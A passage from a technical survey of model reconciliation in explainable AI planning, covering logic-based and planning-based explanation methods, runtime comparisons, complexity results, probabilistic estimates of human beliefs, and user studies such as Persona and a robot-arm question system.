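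The new clause does this only in combination with the false frame axiom. If everything the person believes is true in the situation where the agent's plan works, adding more of the agent's clauses does not rule that situation out. A validity explanation is therefore safe once it has corrected every belief that is false in that situation. The replacement method nearly does this, but to save time it checks only facts relevant to the plan.

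This makes it hard to match the logical explanations with the planning ones. In 2022, Vasileiou and colleagues compared minimally monotonic explanations to the most general supports. But any support from KB_a is already monotonic for the claim that no shorter plan exists, and a general support does not protect validity. They also equated minimally complete explanations with subset-minimal supports, but their 2020 comparison with the smallest supports is more accurate, because a minimally complete explanation is by definition a shortest one.

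The conclusion that no shorter plan exists can be fragile if it depends on a false belief. Someone who thinks the generator will never have run also believes that it will not have run by step 1. When this person learns about switching off and gives up the false rule, they lose their reason for the conclusion, and a one-step plan looks possible unless they also learn that switching off requires a running generator. This is a good reason to take the whole support from KB_a, as Vasileiou and colleagues say planning requires.

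Chakraborti and colleagues found a similar problem in the planning version. They point out that showing the robot's plan can be carried out isn't enough, even if the plan is better than any the person thought possible, because other mistakes in the corrected model may make an even better plan seem possible.

### Plans with continuous change

Classical planning treats actions as instantaneous and facts as true or false. In a hybrid planning problem, actions can take time and quantities can change continuously. The problem also includes processes, such as fuel draining while an engine runs, and events, such as the engine stalling when the tank is empty. Processes and events occur whenever their conditions are true, so the planner cannot choose them directly.

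For these problems, Vasileiou and colleagues replace the SAT solver with a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which can also handle statements about numbers, such as "the fuel level is at least zero". They use an encoding by Michael Cashmore and others that divides a plan into "happenings", the moments when something changes. The encoding represents an action with a duration as a start, an end and a process between them that counts down a timer.

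In the hybrid version of the generator problem, the tank holds 1,020 units of fuel, and the generator burns one unit per unit of time. The plan is to run it for 1,000 units of time, which leaves 20 units of fuel. The person thinks a run takes 2,000 units of time, which would leave the tank 980 units short, and doesn't know that completing the run achieves the goal. The agent's explanation corrects the duration and adds the missing effect. The person has to give up the old duration because it contradicts the new one. Only the false duration makes the plan invalid for the person, since the missing effect is just a gap in their knowledge.

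Vasileiou and colleagues explain only the validity of hybrid plans, not their optimality. No general planner can guarantee an optimal hybrid plan, and even whether a plan exists is undecidable, so no program can answer that question correctly in every case. The number of happenings is also a poor measure of a plan's quality. A car covering a fixed distance needs the fewest happenings if it accelerates once and brakes once, but it arrives sooner if it keeps accelerating until halfway. The hybrid method therefore depends entirely on the validity test, which has the weaknesses described above.

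Mir Md Sajid Sarwar's thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, uses model reconciliation to explain why no plan exists. The method looks for an irreducible infeasible set, the counterpart of an MUS for numerical constraints. Vasileiou and colleagues suggest the same idea for classical problems. If no plan of a given length exists, the clauses contradict each other, and an MUS shows why.

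### Versions based on logic programs

In *Explainable Planning Using Answer Set Programming*, Nguyen, Vasileiou and colleagues write both models as logic programs. In answer set programming, a rule can depend on the absence of information. For example, one rule makes a fact false at the start unless the program lists it as true, and another carries a fact over to the next step unless something changes it. A solver looks for answer sets, which are solutions that the rules support. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) describes finding an optimal plan by trying length 0, then 1, then 2, and stopping at the first length that has an answer set.

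With these rules, the generator plan is invalid for the person who has never heard of switching off. No action in their program makes "has run" true, so it stays false and the plan misses the goal. But the person can now lose conclusions by learning more. If they learn that an action achieves the goal, but not that it has a precondition, their program may allow a shorter plan. They can then no longer conclude that no shorter plan exists, even though they haven't retracted any clause.

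An explanation in this version is a pair of additions and removals, which can concern preconditions, effects, whole actions or the initial state. Nguyen and colleagues compute it in three stages:

1. Find changes that make the agent's plan valid in the person's model.
2. Look for an optimal plan in the corrected model. If its length differs from that of the agent's plan, correct every action in it and look again.
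3. From all the changes collected, select a smallest set that still works.

In the Fetch example, the plan is already valid in the person's model, so the first stage changes nothing. The second stage finds the three-step plan without tucking and corrects the driving action by adding both missing preconditions. Tucking doesn't lower the torso in the person's model, so the shortest plan now has five steps. The program then corrects tucking too, which brings the length to four, as in the robot's plan. The third stage can discard everything except the requirement that the arm be tucked, leaving the minimally complete explanation. Something the person learns later could still invalidate this explanation.

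The same group has also extended the approach beyond planning. *Conditional Updates of Answer Set Programming and Its Application in Explainable Planning* (Nguyen, Son and colleagues, 2020) defines explanations for any query that follows from one logic program but not from another. In 2021, Tran Cao Son and others developed the theory further for problems that can be written as logic programs.

### "Why not this plan instead?"

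Someone who questions a plan often has an alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that answers questions of the form "why A rather than B?" by planning again with B as a requirement. If the person asks why the plan uses an action, the program forbids that action. If the person asks why one action comes before another, the program reverses their order. It then shows the new plan next to the original, and the person can add more requirements. In a study of what people ask about plans, 151 of 168 questions fitted one of seven such forms.

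This method changes the planner's model instead of the person's, and does not need to estimate what the person believes. The survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) suggests that changing the system's model could make explanations actionable. The person may find the alternative acceptable, or even conclude that it is better. Krarup and colleagues assume that the person and the planner largely agree about the actions, the objects and the goal, and differ mainly in their preferences and constraints.

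The comparison works well when the alternative is possible but worse. If the robot's new plan takes six minutes longer, the person has an answer without learning any rules. The comparison works less well when the alternative is impossible. If somebody asks why the Fetch robot tucks its arm, the program forbids tucking and finds no plan. To a person who believes the robot can simply drive off, this reply is no more convincing than the original plan. For hybrid problems, the planner may also fail to find a plan that exists, so Sarwar's thesis adds a separate method for proving that there is no plan within a given bound.

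Model reconciliation can handle the impossible case directly, because φ can be any formula. Let φ be the statement that the person's three-step plan (pick up, drive, put down) does not work. The agent's knowledge base entails φ, and the person's doesn't. Since φ rules out only one plan, its explanation may be shorter than one for optimality. Because φ is entailed, learning more true clauses can't undo it as long as its support comes from KB_a.

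In the Fetch example, either of two one-clause updates would explain φ: "driving requires a tucked arm" or "driving requires a lowered torso". Either would convince the person that the three-step plan fails. But someone who hears only about the torso will conclude that the robot should crouch, and that its actual plan doesn't work either. So when several updates are equally short, the agent should also check that its own plan is valid in the person's model after the update.

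## How fast is it, and against what?

Three studies have timed logic-based methods against rival methods, with conflicting results. Which method is faster depends on how much the agent's and the listener's models differ, how long the plan is and how many objects it involves. All three studies use artificial listeners, made by randomly altering a copy of the agent's model.

### The method to beat

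The usual baseline is a search that Chakraborti and colleagues published in 2017, which later papers call CSZK after its authors' initials. It starts with the person's model and tries single changes, then pairs, and so on. For each changed model, a planner finds the cost of the best plan, and the search stops when the agent's plan costs no more than the best one. To save time, the search first tries changes to actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the person expects.

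The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of differences between the models, and so did the running times in 2017. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences, 109 seconds with five, 600 seconds with seven and almost two hours with ten. Minimally monotonic explanations were usually slower to find. On a problem about planetary rovers, finding one took 2,093 seconds, compared with 101 seconds for a minimally complete explanation.

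### Hitting sets against search

In their 2020 work on hitting sets, Vasileiou and colleagues took twelve problems from the International Planning Competition, four each about stacking blocks, delivering packages and driving rovers. The competition's description of a problem served as the agent's model. To create the person's model, they deleted parts of it in eight different ways. Each run had a limit of 1,500 seconds on a laptop. They could compare the two methods for five kinds of deletion:

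| Deleted from every action | CSZK | Hitting sets |
|---|---|---|
| one precondition | 0.4–18 s | 0.05–4 s |
| one effect | 0.2–3 s | 0.05–1 s |
| one precondition and one effect | 1–141 s | 0.1–125 s |
| several preconditions and effects | no problem solved | 0.2–137 s |
| all preconditions | 130–356 s | 0.2–145 s |

The paper describes the hitting-set method as up to two orders of magnitude faster than CSZK, and its table includes larger differences. On one delivery problem with all preconditions deleted, CSZK took 271 seconds and the hitting-set method took 0.2. But CSZK was faster on the fourth block-stacking problem with one precondition and one effect deleted, taking 9.5 seconds compared with 125 for the hitting-set method. The paper has no comparison for the other three kinds of deletion because the CSZK software either could not handle them or contained errors.

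Vasileiou and colleagues also used twelve formulas from recent SAT competitions. They deleted between 10% and 40% of the clauses from the person's copy and removed literals from a similar share. Removing a literal makes a clause stronger. "No work, or impassable" may become just "impassable", so the simulated person can have false beliefs as well as gaps in knowledge. The conclusion φ was a conjunction of literals that the agent's knowledge base entails.

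The explanations ranged from 3 to 708 clauses. According to the text, the algorithm explained every instance within the time limit, but the table shows two time-outs in 48 runs. The length of an explanation was a poor predictor of running time, since the 708-clause explanation took 92 seconds, while an 8-clause explanation for a different formula took 356. There was no rival program to compare the algorithm with. The results show that it can handle large formulas outside planning, but a 708-clause explanation is too long for a person to use.

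### When search wins

The algorithm that Vasileiou and colleagues tested in 2022 first replaces the person's false formulas, then searches through sets of the agent's formulas in order of increasing cost. It does not use hitting sets, and its explanations are not guaranteed to be the smallest.

On 40 competition problems from ten domains, CSZK was faster in most cases. The logic-based algorithm did better mainly when the person's copy had lost both preconditions and effects. To find out why, Vasileiou and colleagues varied the length of the plan and the length of the explanation separately in block-stacking problems:

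| Steps in the plan | Changes in the explanation | CSZK | Logic-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| 6 | 10 | 500 s | 1 s |
| 26 | 2 | 1 s | 70 s |
| 26 | 6 | 20 s | 73 s |
| 26 | 8 | 313 s | 80 s |
| 26 | 10 | no result | 85 s |

CSZK slows down as explanations get longer, while the logic-based algorithm slows down as plans get longer. For plans of 16 or 26 steps, CSZK is faster when the explanation contains up to six changes and slower when it contains eight or more.

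Vasileiou and colleagues then noticed that their random deletions had rarely made a plan shorter than the agent's look possible to the person, so the tests were mostly about whether the agent's plan works. They ran another test in which the person's model contained false shortcuts, meaning plans that are shorter than the agent's but don't work. With two shortcuts, both methods took three seconds or less. With six, CSZK took about 1,230 seconds and the logic-based algorithm about 12. With ten, CSZK had no result and the logic-based algorithm took about 845 seconds.

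They conclude that logic is the better choice when there are many false shortcuts. However, the explanations in this test also got longer, from two changes for two shortcuts to ten changes for ten. Length probably doesn't fully explain the result, because in the earlier test CSZK never needed more than 20 seconds for an explanation with six changes.

The logic-based algorithm's running times were also no longer steady in this test. Vasileiou and colleagues attribute the steady times in the earlier test to the size of the knowledge base, which doesn't depend on the length of the explanation. The replacement step probably helped too, because it can repair an invalid plan without any search, but it does little about a false shortcut.

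The algorithm also ran on 32 hybrid problems, where it only had to explain that a plan works. It took less than a second in most cases and 38 seconds in the slowest. The researchers knew of no other program at the time that could explain hybrid plans.

### The cost of grounding

Longer plans slow the logic-based methods because a SAT solver needs a grounded knowledge base, in which every general rule has a separate copy for each combination of objects and each time step. If a robot can drive between any two of five rooms, there are 20 driving actions, so the rule "driving requires a tucked arm" becomes 200 clauses for a ten-step plan. CSZK changes the general, or "lifted", description, where the same rule is a single item. Its planner also doesn't need a copy of each action for every time step.

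Some parts of the encoding grow even faster. If every pair of actions needs a clause that prevents both from happening at once, 84 actions require 3,486 clauses per time step, and 12,512 actions require about 78 million. The 2022 algorithm's macro-formulas reduce the number of candidate explanations, but the solver still has to process every copy.

### How hard the planning version is

Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, showed that the planning version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as is finding a smallest support. The planning version is to decide whether there is a set of k changes after which the agent's plan works and every shorter sequence of actions fails.

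The hardness proof turns any formula of the form "there is an X such that, for every Y, ψ holds" into two planning models that differ only in their initial states. An explanation sets X by changing the initial state, and a shorter plan then exists only if some Y makes ψ false. An explanation of the required size therefore exists exactly when the original formula is true.

Explaining a given plan is easier in general than deciding whether any plan exists. The explanation only requires comparing the plan with shorter ones, whereas even the shortest plan for a problem can be exponentially long. Explaining a plan is still harder than finding one within the same length limit, which is NP-complete. Both comparisons assume, as most researchers do, that the complexity classes involved are distinct.

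The same paper argues that CSZK and the 2020 hitting-set method solve different problems. The hitting-set method first makes the plan valid in the person's model, then explains why no shorter plan exists. Suppose the person thinks that an action in the plan has an unmet precondition. The agent can say that the action doesn't have that precondition, or that an earlier action satisfies it. Each correction is a single change, but one of them may make a shorter plan seem possible, and ruling that plan out takes more changes. If the agent chooses the first correction without considering the second stage, its explanation can end up longer than CSZK's.

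Sreedharan and colleagues also say, wrongly, that the 2020 method can never rule out a shortcut that depends on an effect only the person believes in. Suppose the person thinks that ringing a bell opens a door, which would give the robot a shorter route, but in fact nothing opens the door. The method removes only beliefs that contradict the agent's knowledge, and this one doesn't have to, since the robot never needs to ring the bell. But the agent can add its own clause that the door never opens, after which the shortcut fails. The person still believes that the bell opens the door, so they would have to draw the odd conclusion that nobody can ring it.

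### Handing the problem to a planner

In *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) give two ways to translate the whole task into a form that existing planning programs can solve.

Stackelberg planning is a game in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Here, the leader makes up to k corrections to the person's initial state and then carries out the agent's plan. The follower starts from the same corrected state, with its own copy of the facts. It wins if the agent's plan failed or if it can reach the goal in fewer steps. If the follower cannot win, the leader's corrections are an explanation.

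In fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, an action can have several possible outcomes, and the planner needs a strategy that succeeds whatever happens. After the agent's plan, a series of random steps replaces the follower's choices, and each step can be any available action. The strategy succeeds if the agent's plan reaches the goal and the shorter, random sequence does not. The planner therefore has to cover every shorter sequence, and with 84 actions there are more than four billion sequences of five steps.

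Sreedharan and Bercher compared their two translations with the hitting-set program from 2020 and with blind search, a plain version of the 2017 method that tries smaller sets of changes before larger ones. They took five instances from each of four competition domains and created five artificial listeners for each instance by adding or deleting five facts in the initial state, which gave 100 problems. The time limit was 30 minutes.

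| Method | Problems solved | Instances on which it was fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg planning | 100 of 100 | 4 of 20 |
| Blind search | 100 of 100 | 10 of 20 |
| Hitting sets | 70 of 100 | 5 of 20 |
| FOND planning | 18 of 100 | 1 of 20 |

The hitting-set program was fastest on all five block-stacking instances, which have between 40 and 84 actions. It solved neither of the two largest rover instances, which have 892 actions each, and none of the four largest air-travel instances, which have 7,020 or more. The likely reason is grounding, which makes the knowledge base larger but not the explanation longer, because each difference in this study is a single fact about the initial state. Other factors must matter too, since the program solved an air-travel instance with 3,498 actions, more than either rover instance it failed on. Air-travel plans are shorter, averaging 7.4 steps compared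 with 14.6 for the rovers.

Sreedharan and Bercher were surprised by how well blind search did, and suggest that the explanations were short enough for it to find quickly. The smallest explanations averaged between one and about four changes, depending on the instance. The test also limits how much work blind search can face, because five differences allow only 2⁵ = 32 corrected models. With 20 differences, there are 616,666 sets of up to ten changes. The study shows that blind search is good enough when the models are nearly the same, but it can't show how the four methods compare when the models differ a lot.

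### Candidates for a faster solver

Sreedharan and Bercher want to try solvers for formulas with "there is" and "for every", which match the structure of the problem. They also suggest SAT solvers, and methods that start with a simplified problem and add detail only where its solution fails.

One could also keep the hitting-set loop but test each candidate with a planner, which would avoid making a copy of every action for each time step. When a candidate fails because of a shortcut, the planner returns the shortcut, and the next candidate has to block it. But in a planning model, an extra correction can also create a new shortcut, for example by telling the person about a missing effect, so the proof for the logical version does not carry over directly.

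*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* uses a different loop for problems that have no plan but that the person thinks are solvable. The loop takes a route to the goal from the person's model and checks whether it is feasible there. If it is, the loop tests the route in the agent's model, reports the first location where it fails, and corrects the person's model. This repeats until the person's model contains no plan. The work depends on how many routes look possible to the person. Because the loop handles each route separately, the corrections may add up to more than the smallest explanation.

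### What a randomly damaged model can show

Artificial listeners are useful for measuring speed because the researchers know every difference between the two models and can vary one thing at a time. Vasileiou and colleagues did this to separate the effects of plan length and explanation length. It would be hard to find people whose misunderstandings differ in such a controlled way.

But random changes to a model don't resemble real misunderstandings very well. Deleting parts of an action can make it look easier or less useful than it is, but can't give it an effect it lacks, as when someone believes that the bell opens the door. The 2026 study also adds false facts, but only to the initial state. Some deletions are extreme, such as removing every precondition, which would leave a person thinking that a robot can unload a package it isn't carrying.

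Much of the damage also doesn't affect the plan. The averages and standard deviations that Sreedharan and Bercher report imply that at least five of their 100 problems needed no explanation. In the 2022 hybrid tests, deleting a precondition from every action made no difference to the plan in any of the four problems about a simple generator. A real person asks for an explanation because something about the plan seems wrong, so at least one of their mistakes must affect it. Real mistakes are also likely to be related. For example, someone who doesn't know that the Fetch robot can topple over may be wrong about tucking, crouching and driving.

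The best method depends on how many corrections people usually need. If they need one to three, blind search will often be fast enough, and most of the speed advantage of hitting sets is irrelevant. If they need eight or more, search becomes impractical and the logic-based methods are worth the overhead of grounding. None of the timed comparisons used a model obtained from a real person, so they don't show which case is more common.

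## What if the agent does not know what the human believes?

Most of the experiments so far gave the program the artificial listener's exact knowledge base. A real agent has only an estimate of KB_h. The smallest update is especially sensitive to mistakes in that estimate, because the update leaves out everything the agent expects the person to know.

In the corridor example, Ruth believes that there is work in corridor A (w) and that the robot takes corridor B if A is impassable (¬p ∨ b). Suppose she has a colleague who hasn't heard about the work. The table shows how three different guesses by the robot turn out for each of them:

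| The robot assumes the listener believes | So it says | Result for Ruth | Result for her colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| w, ¬p ∨ b | ¬w ∨ p | works | fails |
| ¬p ∨ b | w, ¬w ∨ p | works, one clause too long | works |
| nothing | all three clauses | works, two clauses too long | works, one clause too long |

In the failed case, the colleague learns that work would make the corridor impassable, but doesn't know that any work is happening. An agent that is unsure what someone knows should assume less, because overestimating their knowledge can make an explanation useless, while underestimating it only makes the explanation longer. But assuming less doesn't help with false beliefs. Omar thinks there is no work, so all three explanations fail for him unless he also gives up that belief.

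If the robot is 90% sure that a listener knows about the work, it can give one clause, which will be enough nine times out of ten, or two clauses, which will always be enough. It needs probabilities like this one to choose between them.

### Beliefs with weights

In their work on probabilistic scenarios, first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, Vasileiou and colleagues replace KB_h with a belief base B_h, in which every formula has a positive weight. The weights determine a probability for each situation ω:

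P(ω) = exp(total weight of the formulas that are true in ω) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Violating a soft formula, which has a finite weight, makes a situation less probable, and violating a hard one, whose weight is infinite, makes it impossible. The probability of a formula is the total probability of the situations in which it is true. If all the weights are equal and grow without limit, a formula follows from the belief base exactly when its probability is 1, so ordinary entailment is a limiting case.

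Their worked example uses three propositions, which we can read in terms of the corridor. Let l stand for "the lights in corridor A are on". The robot knows that there is work, that it takes corridor B if there is work, and that the lights are on. A cleaner probably believes that the lights are on, and that there is no work when they are on:

KB_a = { w, ¬w ∨ b, l }, B_h = { (l, 2), (¬l ∨ ¬w, 2) } and φ = b.

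| Work? | Lights? | Total weight | exp(weight) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | on | 4 | 54.6 | 0.711 |
| no | off | 2 | 7.4 | 0.096 |
| yes | on | 2 | 7.4 | 0.096 |
| yes | off | 2 | 7.4 | 0.096 |

The cleaner's formulas don't mention b, so b is true half the time in each row and P(b) = 0.5.

Explanatory gain measures how much an explanation raises the probability of the conclusion. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it in 1960. When an explanation only adds information, the gain is log₂(P(φ | ε) / P(φ)). Telling the cleaner only that there is work has no gain, because P(b | w) is still 0.5. Telling them only the rule ¬w ∨ b raises the probability to 0.55, a gain of 0.15. Telling them both raises it to 1, a gain of 1. Every explanation that entails φ reaches this gain, which is the maximum here.

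However, the cleaner's beliefs give the two statements together a probability of only 0.096. The robot should therefore also suggest a retraction, so the full definition again uses a pair ⟨ε⁺, ε⁻⟩. The additions ε⁺ have to make φ more probable, and assuming that the retraction ε⁻ is false has to make the additions more probable. The gain has a term for each:

G = log₂ [ P(φ | ε⁺) / P(φ) ] + log₂ [ P(ε⁺ | ¬ε⁻) / P(ε⁺) ]

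Explanatory power adds the probabilities of the two parts:

EP = G + γ · ( P(ε⁺) + P(ε⁻) )

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The cleaner has to give up ¬l ∨ ¬w. If that rule is false, there is work and the lights are on, and the additions have a probability of 0.5. The gain is 1 + log₂(0.5 / 0.096) = 3.38. With γ = 0.5, the power is 3.38 + 0.5 × (0.096 + 0.904) = 3.88. The published figures are 3.47 and 3.96, because the paper rounds 0.096 down to 0.09 before dividing.

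### Problems with the measure

Explanatory power, which is meant to rank explanations, favours those that contradict the person. Suppose the robot also has the manager's order (m, ¬m ∨ b) as a reason. The cleaner has no opinion about orders, so these two clauses together have a probability of 0.25 and require no retraction. Their gain is 1, and their power is about 1.1.

The argument about the work therefore scores higher, 3.88 to 1.1, although it requires the cleaner to give up a belief and the order doesn't. The second term of the gain is largest when the additions seemed implausible at first. Power also increases with P(ε⁻), how firmly the person believes what they have to give up. Doubling both of the cleaner's weights raises the power of the argument about the work to 6.35.

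Good's own measure of explanatory power, from 1968, adds γ · log P(ε) instead of γ · P(ε). The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so this term greatly lowers the scores of implausible explanations. If we apply his formula to the additions alone, the order scores 0 and the work scores −0.69, which seems the correct ranking.

It is also unclear whose uncertainty the weights represent. Vasileiou and colleagues use them both because the agent's estimate may be wrong and because people hold beliefs with different degrees of certainty. Suppose the robot thinks that a listener is equally likely to be sure that there is work or sure that there is none. A single distribution over situations gives w a probability of 0.5, just as it would for an undecided listener. But an undecided listener needs evidence of the work, whereas one who is sure needs either no evidence or a correction.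 To tell the two cases apart, the robot would need a distribution over whole knowledge bases.

### The changed algorithm

The probabilistic algorithm filters the agent's clauses before it runs the ordinary one:

1. Give each clause that only the agent has a weight as large as all the person's weights together, and make φ hard.
2. Find the k most probable situations under these weights, where the user chooses k.
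3. Keep only those of the agent's clauses that are true in all k situations.
4. If the remaining clauses, together with those the two parties share, entail φ, run the ordinary reconciliation algorithm on them and ignore the weights from here on.
5. If they don't, reduce k by one and go back to step 3.

Step 2 uses a weighted MaxSAT solver, which looks for the assignment whose satisfied soft clauses have the highest total weight. An explanation that passes the filter is true in all k situations, so its probability is at least the sum of their probabilities. The algorithm can use this sum as a lower bound instead of computing the exact probability, which would require a weighted count of all the situations in which the explanation is true.

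The algorithm works better for the cleaner than explanatory power does. In the two most probable situations, all the clauses that only the robot has are true. In the third, there is no work but there is an order, as the cleaner's beliefs suggest. If k starts at 3 or more, the algorithm removes the clause w, and the robot gives the order as its reason. If k starts at 1 or 2, the algorithm keeps both reasons, and the two explanations tie.

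Vasileiou and colleagues tested this version with k = 200 against the ordinary algorithm on planning problems, scheduling problems and random formulas. They made artificial listeners by deleting between 10% and 50% of the agent's formulas and shortening a similar share, and they chose the weights at random. Each run had a limit of 500 seconds. Over the five levels of damage, the totals were:

| Problems | Runs | Solved by the ordinary algorithm | Solved by the probabilistic algorithm |
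|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | about 188 | 121 | 132 |
| Scheduling | 173 | 156 | 156 |
| Random formulas | about 160 | 129 | 102 |

The probabilistic version was faster on problems that both versions solved, because the filter leaves fewer clauses to search. It often ran out of time on the random formulas while looking for the 200 most probable situations.

These experiments measured speed and explanation length. They didn't test whether using probabilities makes an explanation more likely to work when the agent's estimate is wrong, even though that is the reason for using them. The paper also assumes that the agent already has the belief base, and leaves how to obtain it for future work.

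### Asking the person

One way to find out what people believe is to let them object. Ho Tuan Dung and Tran Cao Son, in *On Model Reconciliation*, describe a robot that starts with no model of the person. In each round, it proposes a plan and a set of corrections, and the person gives one of four replies:

- They accept the plan as optimal.
- They already have some of the corrections.
- The plan doesn't work, for a reason that they give.
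- They have a shorter plan.

The robot uses the reply to work out what to propose next, trying smaller sets of corrections first. In one example, block A is on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The robot plans to lift A off, put it down, pick up B and stack it on A. The person replies that stacking B on A is enough. The robot points out that it has to be holding B first. The person then suggests picking up B and stacking it, and the robot answers that it can only pick up a block that has nothing on top of it. The person now agrees.

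The person has a third false belief, that one can unstack a block from another block it isn't on. The robot doesn't discover this belief, because it makes no difference to the plan. In a later problem with three blocks, the belief leads the person to suggest a plan that can't work, and the robot then corrects the belief. The robot learns about a gap in the person's knowledge only when the gap affects a plan they discuss, so nobody has to describe their whole view of the task.

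Dung and Son tested the method on twelve planning problems with six kinds of altered model. The dialogues took between one and seven rounds. Longer explanations didn't always need more rounds; one with 41 changes took three. The method found the same answers as earlier programs that were given the person's model, but it was usually slower because both sides have to plan again during the dialogue. In the slowest case, planning took 4,120 of the 4,124 seconds.

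In these tests, the "person" was a second program that always told the truth, understood every message and could compute an optimal plan. Real people can often give the fourth reply, since "why don't you just put B on A?" already contains a shorter plan. The third reply is harder because they must follow the plan step by step and name the condition that fails.

Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020), in *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*, make the person's task much easier. As Dung and Son describe it, the robot shows the person an initial state, a goal and a plan, and the person answers only yes or no. Each answer can at best halve the number of possible models, so if there are 20 possible differences in any combination, identifying the right model takes at least 20 questions in the worst case. The robot can ask fewer if it only needs to choose an explanation. To decide what to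 tell Ruth's colleague, for example, it only has to ask whether they know about the work.

In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) train a simple labelling model instead of using an explicit model of the person. The labelling model helps the agent decide which information would reconcile the person's view of the task with its own. The method works for tasks in which actions have uncertain results, and the person may be wrong about how likely a result is or how much it is worth. Because the agent has no KB_h in which to check the conclusion, it can predict that an explanation will succeed but cannot prove it.

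### Inferring beliefs from a conversation

*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) estimates a person's beliefs from the arguments that the person and an agent exchange. Its method, Persona, starts by giving all situations the same probability. Each argument has a probability p, which is how likely the person thinks it is to be true. Persona rescales the probabilities of the situations in which the argument's premises are true so that they add up to p, and the probabilities of the other situations so that they add up to 1 − p.

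Their example has eight situations, each with a probability of 0.125. The premises of the agent's argument are true in two of them. If p is 0.67, the probability of each of these two rises to about 0.34, and that of each of the other six falls to about 0.055.

People may report their confidence on different scales, so Persona first converts their ratings into probabilities. The conversion draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, which holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. For each person, one parameter sets the rating that corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a second sets how strongly the person distorts probabilities. With one pair of parameter values, a rating of 0.6 becomes the 0.67 in the example.

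To test this, Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and analysed data from 184. Participants discussed with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. In each of up to five rounds, they rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, chose one of three counterarguments and ranked four views of the venue. The researchers fitted the two parameters to a person's earlier rankings and then predicted the next ranking.

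Persona predicted the rankings significantly better than two existing methods in all four rounds they tested. The comparison with its own simpler version, which uses the same update without personal parameters, is less clear:

| Round predicted | p-value for Persona beating the simpler version |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.426 |

These tests are one-sided, so the two p-values of 0.047 are weak evidence. Persona was no better than the simpler version at predicting how strongly people believed individual arguments (p = 0.569), though both clearly beat an earlier method. The study gives good support for updating an estimate during a conversation, but much less for fitting parameters to each person.

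Even the simple update required people to rate every argument, and fitting Persona's parameters also required their rankings of the four views. The arguments were already in logical form, and the researchers leave translation from ordinary language to future work. They also didn't use the estimates to choose explanations, so it isn't known how accurate an estimate must be to improve the explanations.

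If the agent starts with equal probabilities, it gives three unrelated facts only a 1/8 probability of all being true, so it starts out fairly sure that the person doesn't believe all three. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024), an earlier version of this work, describes this starting point as agnosticism about the person. Underestimating what the person believes is probably better for explanation than overestimating it, since it leads the agent to say too much instead of too little.

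An agent that talks to the same person repeatedly can also remember what it has told them. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) gives a language model a separate memory that tracks each user's estimated knowledge, so that the robot doesn't repeat explanations the user has already understood. But people forget, so an agent that assumes they know everything it has told them risks saying too little again.

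These methods are hard to compare because they measure different things, such as plans, yes-or-no answers and rankings. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a workshop, lists as an open question whether researchers can meaningfully compare such measurements, even within one study.

### A robot that works from the question

Besch and colleagues avoid estimating KB_h by starting from what the person asks. "Why can't you pour into the green mug?" already implies that the person expects the robot to know about mugs, see this one and be able to pour into it. The language model in their wheelchair-mounted robot arm checks the question against the robot's records for five possible misunderstandings:

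- The robot doesn't know this kind of object.
- It knows the object but doesn't see one now.
- It has never learned the action.
- It has learned the action, but a precondition is missing.
- There is no obstacle, and the robot can do what the person wants.

The system explains the first problem it finds. If the robot is mistaken, the person can correct it. For example, if the person says "but the microwave is open!", the system changes the robot's record of the microwave. If the robot has missed an object, the system can suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view. The person can correct facts about the current scene, but usually can't teach the robot a new kind of object or action.

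The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded or invented episodes, running each one three times. In every run, it correctly explained whether an object was missing from the robot's records. It named the right missing precondition in 78.8% of runs and suggested a correct recovery in 78.1%. A model that saw only the camera image and the question did considerably worse on all three. Many of the precondition errors came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, the robot stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. A small dictionary of such names raised the accuracy on preconditions to 92.4%.

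These percentages measure how well the system finds the relevant entry in the robot's records. One of the researchers and the language model that produced the answers did the grading, though their grades agreed closely. No users took part, so the study doesn't show whether people would understand the explanations or whether their questions would reveal what they had misunderstood. The method also depends on people asking about something specific, and a question like "Why did you do that?" would give it much less information.

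### When the listener is not there yet

Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* that model reconciliation is the wrong approach for end-of-shift reports, which workers often have to write before anyone knows who will read them. The next worker may not have been chosen yet, their prior knowledge is unknown, and they can't answer questions in advance, so any model of that person would be a guess that nobody could check.

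One system reconciles two accounts of a task, the computer's log and the outgoing worker's report. It turns both into simple facts, such as "Lily is in room 1", and records the source of each. It marks contradictions and removes facts that later events have made out of date. A language model then writes a handover report from the remaining facts.

In a test of the system, 13 students played a ten-minute game in which they fetched medicine and carried messages for five patients, and then wrote a report for a successor. The researchers scored each report by how much searching it would save the successor and how much its errors would cause. The students' reports saved a median of 159 units of effort, compared with 549 for the system's report. The median extra effort caused by errors fell from 136 to 46. Most of the remaining errors came from the students' reports and concerned things that the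 log didn't record.

The benefit of the extra structure depended on the language model. With GPT-4.1-mini, giving the model the log and the student's report in a single prompt saved a similar amount of effort, but the median penalty for errors was 180. With the stronger GPT-5.6-terra, the single prompt did as well as the full system or slightly better. The full system still has the advantage that someone can trace each fact to its source.

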